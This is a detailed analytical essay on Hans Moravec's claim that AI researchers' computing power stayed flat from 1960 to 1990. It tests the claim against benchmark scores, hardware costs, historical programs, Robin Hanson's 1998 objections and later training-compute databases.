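Chess clearly followed a second, rising curve. Among general-purpose computers, Cray Blitz in 1986 examined 38 to 62 times as many positions per second as the Cyber 176 did in 1977, a rise of 50 to 58 per cent a year. Computing power per dollar grew slightly more slowly, at 47 per cent a year, though better programming accounts for part of the rise in chess. With special hardware, the rise to Deep Thought was 67 per cent a year.

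From C.mmp in 1978 to Sphinx II in 1992, the speed of computers used in speech research rose about 38-fold, or 30 per cent a year, somewhat faster than the 23 per cent for Nordhaus's representative computers. The estimate depends on only two machines, and most of Sphinx II's speed came from circuits that could only process signals. Still, Moravec should have listed speech among his exceptions to the plateau. Some of the best-known AI research of the 1980s, including speech research and the road-following work on Warp, used machines well above 1 MIPS.

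Most other AI researchers had no such machine, mainly because they lacked the money, Moravec told Hanson. He wrote that even the "few millions" spent over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. His spending figure is far too low. If a third of the 7,000 Lisp machines built by 1988 went to research laboratories at about $65,900 each, those laboratories spent around $154 million on them, enough for 17 Cray-1s with disks. The one-third share is a guess, but even a tenth of the machines would have cost as much as five Crays.

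A supercomputer would have been a poor purchase for researchers who programmed in Lisp. With the Lisp system available in the early 1980s, a Cray ran the Boyer theorem prover only about six and a half times as fast as a standard Symbolics 3600, but a Cray-1 cost as much as about 137 Symbolics machines at their 1986 price.

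## The rise after 1990 and the 1998 dispute over whose computer counts

Moravec's curve rises too steeply after 1990. It shows AI researchers' computers doubling in speed every year, but the processors on sale gained only 50 to 60 per cent a year. Part of the difference arises because Moravec changed whose computers he counted. Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, asked him about that choice in March 1998, and Moravec answered only part of the question.

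### Moravec's figures and the benchmark scores

In his 1998 article, Moravec put the power available to individual AI programs at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, a 17-fold rise in four years. In the book preview, he described a slower and later rise, with personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, which is about 78 per cent a year. In his 2000 article, he gave 1,000 MIPS for 2000. If the 1998 figure was 500, speed had grown by only 41 per cent a year since 1998.

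SPEC scores provide a check, since Moravec counts each SPEC92 point as 1 MIPS and each SPEC95 point as 40 MIPS. DiMarco (1995) lists SPEC92 scores in a later edition of his table, and MicroDesign Resources' *Chart Watch* (1997) lists SPEC95 scores for processors on sale that December. A 300-megahertz Pentium II scored 11.9 for whole-number work, which converts to 11.9 × 40 = 476 MIPS.

The factor of 40 seems about right. DEC's Alpha 21164 processor scored 341 on SPEC92 at 300 megahertz and 17.0 on SPEC95 at 600 megahertz. Multiplying 17.0 by 40 gives 680, almost exactly twice 341, as expected from doubling the clock rate.

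The table compares Moravec's figures with computers on the market. The article's figures for 1992, 1993, and the years between 1994 and 1998 assume his yearly doubling. The 1998 scores, from an online table called *microprocessor summary*, are for Intel's low-cost Celeron processor.

| Year | Moravec's article (MIPS) | Moravec's book preview (MIPS) | Sun computers (MIPS) | Personal computers (MIPS) |
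|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 7.5 | – | 14 to 40 | 18 to 32 |
| 1993 | 15 | 10 | 45 to 65 | 32 to 67 |
| 1994 | 30 | – | 43 to 105 | 51 to 96 |
| 1995 | 60 | 30 | 60 to 131 | 70 to 140 |
| 1997 | 250 | over 100 | 416 | 285 to 476 |
| 1998 | 500 | – | – | 480 to 524 |

The article's figure for 1994 was about a third of the speed of a new Pentium. It matched a good personal computer of 1992, which is believable for a laboratory that kept its machines for a few years. But its figure for 1998, 500 MIPS, was the speed of a brand-new personal computer, which few researchers could have had when the journal received the article in December 1997. If the typical researcher of 1998 had a 233-megahertz Pentium, an older design that ran at 285 MIPS, the rise from 1994 was 76 per cent a year.

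Moravec's own examples fall both above and below his curve. In 1996 EQP, a theorem prover at Argonne National Laboratory, solved a sixty-year-old algebra problem on a 50 MIPS computer, below the curve's 125 MIPS for that year. In 1993 Xavier, a Carnegie Mellon robot, mapped a corridor while controlled by a SPARCstation 2, which DiMarco lists at 22 MIPS, above the curve's 15.

### Was there a sharp bend at 1990?

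Industry figures show no sharp change in the growth of processor speed at 1990. In *Processor Performance* (January 1995), Gwennap traced Intel's personal computer processors back to 1979. Their speed rose about 40 per cent a year until the 486 of 1989 and 50 per cent a year afterwards. The fastest reduced-instruction-set processors gained about 55 per cent a year from 1986 onwards, with no change around 1990. Better compilers added 5 to 10 percentage points, which brought the total close to 60 per cent. The textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Computer Design* dates the acceleration to the mid-1980s, when growth in microprocessor speed went from 35 to 58 per cent a year.

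Sun's computers followed the same pattern. The Sun-3/75 of 1985 ran at about 1.7 MIPS, the SPARCstation 1 of 1989 at 10, and a Sun server of 1997 at 416. Speed therefore grew by 56 per cent a year before 1989 and 59 per cent after. The server probably cost more than a workstation, so the second rate may be a little high.

The trend still bends upward if it follows the typical AI researcher's computer, which stayed near 1.5 relative MIPS until about 1990 or 1991. But the rise began with a roughly fivefold jump to machines that had been on sale since 1989. Speed then grew by 61 to 74 per cent a year, from 10 MIPS in 1991 to between 285 and 480 in 1998.

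The jump explains most of the extra steepness in Moravec's curve, which rises 250-fold in eight years from an implied 2 MIPS in 1990. At the textbook's rate of 58 per cent a year, processors became 39 times faster in that time. The remaining factor of about six arises because the curve starts with a five-year-old design and ends with a new one.

Moravec explained the rise in his 2003 article by saying that laboratories were saturated with computers by 1990, so further gains went into faster machines instead of more of them. This is plausible, because a laboratory has little use for a second workstation on every desk.

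### Sphinx II and its extra circuits

Sphinx II, Carnegie Mellon's speech program of 1992, had a 15 MIPS workstation and 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. A chart could place it at 15 MIPS, the speed available to any other program on the workstation, or at 115, counting both. Growth to 500 MIPS in 1998 works out to 79 per cent a year from 15 MIPS, close to Moravec's annual doubling, but only 28 per cent a year from 115.

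Carnegie Mellon had used extra hardware for speech before. *BEAM. An accelerator for speech recognition* (Bisiani, Anantharaman and Butcher, 1989) described a machine that ran the first Sphinx. The machine took about 1.3 seconds to recognise each second of speech, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a grammar that left the equivalent of 60 equally likely choices for the next word. BEAM used only standard chips, but its designers built it to run Sphinx and similar systems, so a MIPS rating would be a poor guide to its speed on other work.

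The speed of the next accelerator, PLUS, is easier to estimate because it used ordinary processors. According to Bisiani's *The PLUS Accelerator*, each unit had a 25-megahertz Motorola 88000 and up to 32 megabytes of main memory, and performed roughly like a high-end workstation. DiMarco lists a Data General computer with the same kind of processor at 17.4 MIPS. By December 1990, Sphinx was running on a three-unit PLUS, which would have had about 52 MIPS before any losses from communication. The group had made 40 units, most of them still untested, and planned systems of 8 and 16 units, the larger of which would have had about 280 MIPS. At least one AI project therefore had tens of MIPS of general-purpose computing in the year when Moravec's chart begins to rise from 1.

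General-purpose processors soon took over the work of the special circuits. Tech Monitor reported that DEC's chief executive, Robert Palmer, demonstrated Sphinx II transcribing his speech in real time on an Alpha computer, with a 2,500-word vocabulary. A DEC engineer said the methods dated from the mid to late 1980s, but hardware fast enough to run them was new. According to DiMarco, desktop Alphas ran at 46 to 111 MIPS in April 1993. If Palmer used one of the faster models, it nearly matched the combined rating of the 1992 workstation and circuits, which suggests 115 MIPS is a fair figure for Sphinx II itself.

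Speech recognition with larger vocabularies needed more computing power. Ravishankar reported in a doctoral thesis on Sphinx II that a 20,000-word task took about three times real time on a 175-megahertz Alpha workstation. DiMarco's scores for DEC workstations at that clock rate are 84 and 114, so real-time recognition would have required roughly 250 to 340 MIPS.

Better software, as well as faster hardware, made special circuits unnecessary. In *Search Algorithms for Software-Only Real-Time Recognition with Very Large Vocabularies*, Nguyen, Schwartz and colleagues at Bolt, Beranek and Newman credited better search methods with making real-time speech recognition possible on one workstation. They also argued for avoiding special and parallel hardware altogether. Some of the improvement that Moravec attributed to MIPS therefore came from more efficient programs.

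### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought Moravec's article might make him much more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive, but he complained that it did not deal with obvious objections. In the journal's published exchange, Hanson began with the question of whose computer mattered. His argument has four steps:

1. Moravec blames AI's slow progress from 1960 to 1990 on the constant speed of its computers. The speed of some researchers' computers must therefore set the pace of progress.
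2. That could be the speed of the typical researcher's machine or of the best available machine.
3. If the typical machine sets the pace, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing everyone else.
4. If the best available machine sets the pace, the speed of an ordinary workstation in 1990 is the wrong evidence. Moravec has to show what the fastest machine was throughout the thirty years.

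On the fourth step, Hanson said he thought AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990. The second step leaves out the possibility that progress depends on the number of researchers as well as the speed of their machines. Moravec eventually adopted a similar position.

### Money, opinion and the seven-year advantage

Moravec answered that AI researchers had gone without faster machines mainly because they lacked money, and partly because McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that such machines were unnecessary.

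Both reasons could explain a low maximum, but neither establishes what the maximum was. Moravec's reply mentioned the CDC and Cray computers used for chess and the Connection Machines at a few AI laboratories, but it gave no speeds for the best machines of 1960 to 1990. The Connection Machine test he described took place in 1992, when workstations had already caught up. He therefore left Hanson's fourth step mostly unanswered. The chess and speech projects of the 1970s and 1980s suggest that a proper list of the fastest machines would have weakened his case.

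He dealt with the third step more directly. Giving the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites to the remaining 1 per cent would have made each of those sites 100 times as powerful. He called this "about a seven year advantage", because a hundredfold gain takes log₂(100) = 6.6 years when power doubles every year. But that was his doubling rate for the 1990s. He gives a doubling time of 18 months for the 1980s, which would have made the advantage ten years, and two years for earlier decades, which would have made it thirteen.

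Moravec expected the political reaction to such a plan to cut AI funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still work by Moravec's logic. If a hundredth of the researchers shared a tenth of the money, each would have ten times as much as before. At one doubling a year, that is an advantage of a little over three years. Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse the plan for 1998.

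Moravec did not endorse it. He said that computing power was the pacing factor at the time, though other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases. He added that commercial competition would find the best trade-off between "faster typewriters and more monkeys". This position is reasonable, but it means that the speed of a researcher's machine does not set the pace by itself.

He gave a different argument in his 2003 article. He accepted that mobile robots might have developed sooner on supercomputers but called this pointless, because a robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, worth perhaps $10 an hour, while a supercomputer cost at least $500 an hour. That is a good reason not to sell such a robot but a weaker reason not to do the research, because if computing costs halve every year, $500 falls to $10 in under six years, and a laboratory that had started early would have a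 working program ready.

### The staffing model

A few days later, Moravec offered a simple model of how money, researchers and computers might combine. In his model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a fully supported workstation, which runs at 100 MIPS in year 1. Full human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The cost of computing halves each year, and in any given year, twice the money buys twice the speed.

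Going from 100 to 100 million MIPS takes about 20 doublings, so at one doubling a year, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach the goal in about year 20. Giving each researcher k times as much computing gets them there log₂(k) years sooner. Moravec worked out three cases with fewer people. The last two columns below add the total working time available and the result if all the money saved on salaries also went to computers.

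| Researchers | Computing power each, relative to a workstation | Moravec's arrival year | Researcher-years available | Arrival year with saved salaries spent on computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 | 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 | 12.4 |

Moravec divided the $100 million computer budget among fewer people but did not add the saved salaries to it. With 500 researchers, salaries would take $50 million of the original $200 million a year, leaving $300,000 of computing for each person, three times the original amount instead of twice. With ten researchers, each would have $19.9 million. Moravec therefore understated the advantage of concentrating the money on fewer people by about half a year to a year and a half.

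The arrival years also depend on the remaining researchers making every necessary discovery in time, as Moravec said himself. The ten would have 140 researcher-years to do what the thousand did in 20,000, so each would have to be about 143 times as productive. He doubted that they could be, because he thought many advances depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Even if they succeeded, their AI would cost $10 million a year to run, and most people would have to wait several more years to afford one.

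Hanson accepted this as the start of a model but said it lacked a production function, the economists' term for a formula that would here give the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any speed of machine. Combined with the number of trials needed and the expected improvement in hardware, that formula could be used to calculate the best research plan. He added that if each extra researcher was no less useful than the one before, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day hardware became cheap enough, and then hire millions of people.

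A simple example shows how much depends on the missing formula. Suppose the rate of useful results is N × Pᵇ, where N is the number of researchers, P is the computing power each one has, and b measures how much extra power helps. Cutting 1,000 researchers to 10 and giving each 100 times the power multiplies the rate by 0.01 × 100ᵇ:

- If b is 1.5, results come ten times as fast.
- If b is 1, the rate does not change.
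- If b is 0.5, it falls to a tenth.

Moravec's remark about lottery tickets implies that b is below 1, at least for very small groups. He gave no evidence for any value.

The lottery-ticket argument also creates a problem for his account of the plateau, in which N grew greatly while P stayed the same. For any value of b, the formula then gives faster progress because more people were buying tickets, so the field should not have "marked time".

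Moravec could reply that some tasks are impossible below a certain speed, however many people work on them. His model treats human-level AI this way, and the slow vision programs of the 1970s are a good example. But a threshold explains only why those tasks remained unsolved, not why progress was slow on problems that a 1 MIPS machine could handle.

### Pooled workstations

Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen networked workstations over holidays, which is evidence against measuring AI's computing power one machine at a time. If he used 36 SPARCstation 2s at 20 MIPS each, they would have provided 720 MIPS, more than his curve reaches in 1998. A single workstation would have needed just over two years to do what all 36 could do in three weeks.

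On his chart, that program would appear at 20 MIPS. The error would be as large for the plateau years. In 1966 Stanford's AI laboratory had one PDP-6, which ran at about 0.25 MIPS. A laboratory with 30 Sun-3s in 1988 would have had a total of 54 MIPS, more than 200 times as much, although each machine was only about seven times as fast as the PDP-6.

A learning program that could be split into independent parts could use most of that total at night or over a holiday, so the dilution Moravec described limited it much less. The speed of one machine was still the better measure for a robot that needed an answer within a second. Moravec's claim about the power available to "individual AI programs" is therefore much stronger for robotics than for machine learning.

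### Speed or knowledge

Hanson's second objection was that Moravec had chosen his examples from fields where speed obviously mattered, such as chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason. They worked on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and attributed their slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge someone had to enter. If they were right, there was no reason to expect faster hardware to improve their results.

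Moravec replied that they had copied only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most intelligence was unconscious and would need trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked again whether collecting all that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec answered that engineers could proceed by trial and error, as evolution had, but he conceded that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had attempted.

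Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, supported Hanson with the example of the Fifth Generation project, a large Japanese effort of the 1980s. The project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but Duch thought little came of it. Moravec pointed to the robots around him, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s and were driving across the country by 1998. Moravec's example supports the view that speed matters in robotics, but Hanson had already granted that such fields might depend on it.

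Moravec's own article contained a better answer, which he did not use. Sphinx II learned its models of words automatically from hundreds of hours of recorded speech from thousands of volunteers, so nobody had to write down by hand how each word sounded. Faster computers made that kind of learning practical, so in speech recognition, at least, they also helped researchers acquire knowledge. Moravec would still have had to show that the same method could work for the common sense and expert knowledge that Hanson's researchers were trying to collect.

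## How much computation single AI programs used, as later records count it

A program can make up for a slow processor by running longer, so the total number of operations it uses may grow even if computers do not get faster. For learning programs, estimates of that total doubled roughly every two years before 2010, but growth was very uneven during the plateau years. In the main database of such estimates, no program used more operations than a 1960 perceptron (a simple pattern-learning network) until 1987. By the end of 1989, the largest total was about 2,000 times the perceptron's.

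### Speed multiplied by time

A program's total computation is the speed of the machine, multiplied by the program's share of it and by the running time. A program that has a 1 MIPS computer to itself for a day executes:

- 1,000,000 instructions per second × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10¹⁰ instructions

With a tenth of the machine, it would need ten days to do the same work.

The longest run that Moravec mentions is the one by the theorem prover EQP. It proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that a short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. He writes that EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer:

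- 35 days × 86,400 seconds = 3.02 million seconds
- 3.02 million seconds × 50 million instructions per second = 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions

Arthur Samuel's checkers program is a good comparison because he reported how long it ran. The table also includes the preparation of Harpy's speech network and the vision programs that, according to Moravec, found objects in a cluttered bin in "an hour or so at 10 MIPS".

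| Program | Speed (MIPS) | Running time | Total instructions | Time on a 1 MIPS machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | 0.04 | 10 hours | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 24 minutes |
| Preparing Harpy's network, 1976 | 1.8 | 13 hours | 8.4 × 10¹⁰ | 23 hours |
| Finding objects in a bin | 10 | 1 hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10 hours |
| EQP, 1996 | 50 | 5 weeks | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 years |

EQP used about 105,000 times as many instructions as Samuel's program, because its computer was 1,250 times as fast and its run was 84 times as long. Even on a 1 MIPS machine, a five-week run would have used 3 × 10¹² instructions, 2,100 times Samuel's total.

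However, researchers could wait only so long for a result. EQP's proof would have taken a KL-10, running nothing else, two years and eight months. The Cyber 176 that ran Northwestern's chess program could have done it in a little over three months, but researchers were unlikely to get a supercomputer for that long to run a theorem prover. Moravec's faster machines of the 1990s therefore made a real difference to this kind of work.

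The EQP total depends on two figures, and Moravec cites no source for either. If the successful run took one week instead of five, the total would be 3 × 10¹³, still about 21,000 times Samuel's. Two programs chosen because someone recorded their running times also can't establish a trend, especially since one learned a game and the other searched for a proof.

### Estimating the training compute of old programs

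Researchers have collected many more totals for programs that learn. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, argued that the most relevant number was the computation used to train a single model, and not the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data centre. For a neural network, the usual calculation is:

training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

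The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The factor of 3 covers running the network forwards to get an answer and backwards to work out how to adjust it. A network that needs 10,000 multiply-adds per example and sees 1,000 examples 100 times would use 6 × 10⁹ operations. At one instruction per operation, a 1 MIPS computer would finish in 100 minutes. At ten instructions per operation, which a machine without special circuits for fractions might need, training would take about 17 hours.

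Where a publication gave too little detail for this, OpenAI multiplied the hardware's peak speed by the training time and by a guess at the fraction of that speed the program used. The usual guess for ordinary processors was 17 per cent. The two methods gave similar totals for AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012: about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations.

In 2019, OpenAI added older systems to its analysis of training compute. It found that training compute doubled about every two years from the perceptron, which it dated to 1959, until 2012. The researchers rebuilt the old models and counted their operations when possible, but many papers had left out details of the computer. They aimed for these older estimates to be accurate only to an order of magnitude.

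Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used a larger collection in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, noting that OpenAI's addition contained just ten papers. Their trend for 1952 to 2009, based on 19 systems, has a doubling time of 21.3 months, with a 95 per cent range of 17 to 29 months. After 2010 the doubling time fell to about six months.

If the earlier rate had applied throughout the plateau, training compute would have grown as follows between 1960 and 1990:

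- 360 months ÷ 21.3 = 16.9 doublings
- 2¹⁶·⁹ = about 120,000

The range of doubling times implies growth of anywhere from about 5,000-fold to 2.4 million-fold. The central figure is close to Moravec's hundred-thousandfold growth in general computing power. But a line fitted to 58 years of data can rise steadily even through a period when computation barely grew, so the systems of 1960 to 1990 need to be examined separately.

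### The systems dated 1960 to 1990

The collection has since grown into a public database run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. On 13 June 2026 it held 3,545 models, 215 of them from before 2010. Epoch AI calls its coverage of those years "quite sparse", because staff took the entries from textbooks and reviews and did not search systematically.

Epoch grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the figures, some totals for older models count operations on whole numbers rather than fractions. A twofold difference between two early programs therefore means little.

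A table of notable models that Epoch AI published with an analysis of training hardware, running to September 2025, lists 38 dated from 1960 to 1990. Only 22 have an estimate of training compute. These are some of them, with the time each would have taken on a 1 MIPS computer at one instruction per operation:

| Program | Date | Training operations | Time at 1 MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | March 1960 | 7.2 × 10⁸ | 12 minutes |
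| ADALINE | June 1960 | 6.6 × 10³ | under 0.01 seconds |
| IBM speaker verification | November 1966 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 2 minutes |
| Cognitron | September 1975 | 5.2 × 10⁶ | 5 seconds |
| Neocognitron | April 1980 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 4.5 minutes |
| Back-propagation | October 1986 | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 11 minutes |
| NETtalk | June 1987 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 8 hours |
| AT&T digit recognition | November 1989 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 2 days |
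| Zip CNN | December 1989 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 17 days |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 22 estimates gives a doubling time of about 26 months, with a 95 per cent range of 20 to 41 months. At that rate, computation grows about 13,000-fold over thirty years, with a range of roughly 450-fold to 360,000-fold.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because it treats the entries as independent when three are versions of NETtalk. Half of the estimates date from June 1987 or later, and the Cognitron is the only one between November 1966 and April 1980. Leaving out only ADALINE lengthens the doubling time from 26 months to 31.

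The line also doesn't show a sharp change after 1986. The 11 estimates up to the end of that year give a doubling time of about three and a half years, but they are so scattered that they are also consistent with no growth. The largest is for the perceptron of 1960. NETtalk then used 39 times as many operations as the perceptron, and Zip CNN, a Bell Laboratories network that read handwritten postcodes, used about 2,100 times as many.

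The 26 flat years followed by growth support Moravec less strongly than they first appear to, because the totals before 1987 are surprisingly small. In a day, a 1 MIPS computer could have executed 120 times as many instructions as the perceptron's training had operations. Even if each operation needed ten instructions, the training would have taken only two hours. A 1 MIPS machine was therefore fast enough to train much larger learning programs than those on the list.

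The perceptron's 7.2 × 10⁸ operations would have taken an IBM 704 at least five hours. Back-propagation, published in 1986, used slightly fewer operations, and a VAX-11/780 could have executed them in well under an hour. Computers had become faster, but the researchers evidently didn't need the extra speed to demonstrate back-propagation.

A better training method, back-propagation, probably explains much of the jump that followed. It calculates how to adjust every connection in a network with several layers. Once researchers knew that it worked, they had a good reason to build larger networks and train them for longer. Faster workstations arrived at about the same time. If the perceptron ran at 0.04 MIPS and Zip CNN at 10, faster computers account for a factor of 250 and longer runs for the remaining factor of about eight. Zip CNN would have taken 17 days on a 1 MIPS computer and less than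 two on a 10 MIPS workstation.

Small totals may not prove that speed did not matter. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run, because papers rarely reported the trial runs before it. A final run of 12 minutes could have followed hundreds of failed ones. Researchers may also have chosen small problems because they knew what their computers could handle. The recorded learning programs used little computation before 1987, but the records don't count any larger experiments that people gave up on.

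### Why totals can rise while the typical machine stays the same

Training compute could have grown steadily through the plateau without contradicting Moravec's claim about ordinary AI computers, because programs could run for longer or on more machines. A program that runs for five weeks does 840 times as much work as one that runs for an hour on the same machine. Pooling idle workstations, as Moravec did over holidays, also raises the total without making any one computer faster.

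Both collections also select the systems most likely to have had unusual resources. Epoch counts a model as notable if, for example, it was the best at its task, was widely cited, or cost a lot to train. The median researcher's project would rarely qualify. Sevilla and colleagues point out that obscure papers are easier to find if they are recent. They expected a larger sample to contain many more small projects from recent years than from early ones, which would slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010.

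Most AI research of the plateau years is missing from Epoch's database because Epoch accepts only programs that learned from data and that someone had actually trained. That excludes EQP and most of the Lisp programs that laboratories ran on PDP-10s and Lisp machines, as well as the program that steered the Stanford Cart. Epoch includes Deep Blue in its list of notable models but gives no compute estimate for it. A database of training compute can't show whether theorem provers or planning programs had more computing power in 1985 than in 1965.

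Some entries also have little to do with the speed of a general-purpose computer. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff built ADALINE as an electrical circuit, so its 6,600 operations are a count of the equivalent arithmetic. Late in the period, researchers ran a version of NETtalk on a Connection Machine.

OpenAI also concluded from its older data that the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, had only a small effect on the compute used to train models. It suggested that the trend reflected the limits of available hardware and how much people were willing to spend on larger experiments. A small effect would count against Moravec's account of shrinking budgets in the 1970s, but ten papers spread over half a century are too few to reveal a gap of several years, and Epoch's longer list has only one estimate for that decade.

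### The claim in 2025 and 2026

People still cite the plateau as an established fact. Samuel Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, used it to support what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything", the view that progress in AI comes mainly from more computing power. Albanie, a computer vision researcher who now works on evaluating AI systems, wrote that he adopted this view in 2021, when a simple system trained with far more compute beat the specialised designs he had spent months on.

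Albanie retells Moravec's history of the plateau and his explanation for it, but slightly changes the claim. Moravec wrote about the power available to individual AI programs, while Albanie writes that the power available to "a typical AI researcher" was essentially flat for thirty years. Albanie's version is harder to defend because researchers who moved from a shared PDP-10 to their own workstation gained so much computing power.

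Other writers shared the essay. The blog New Savanna reprinted part of it on 8 January 2026 in a post titled *The compute theory of everything*. *The Compute Theory of Everything*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quoted at length the account of the plateau in Moravec's 1998 article, calling it a "fascinating economic explanation" for AI's slow progress. The newsletter's writer had doubted that human-level AI was near, but wrote that the old essays made him less sure of that.

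Neither Albanie nor the newsletter compares Moravec's figures with the speeds of the machines he named. Hanson's 1998 objection also included no measurements. OpenAI's 2019 addition comes closer to an independent check because it covers the same decades with separately estimated numbers. But it measures the computation in a few well-known learning programs, and it does not list the computers that AI laboratories owned or show how many people shared them. A published test of the plateau against such a list is hard to find.
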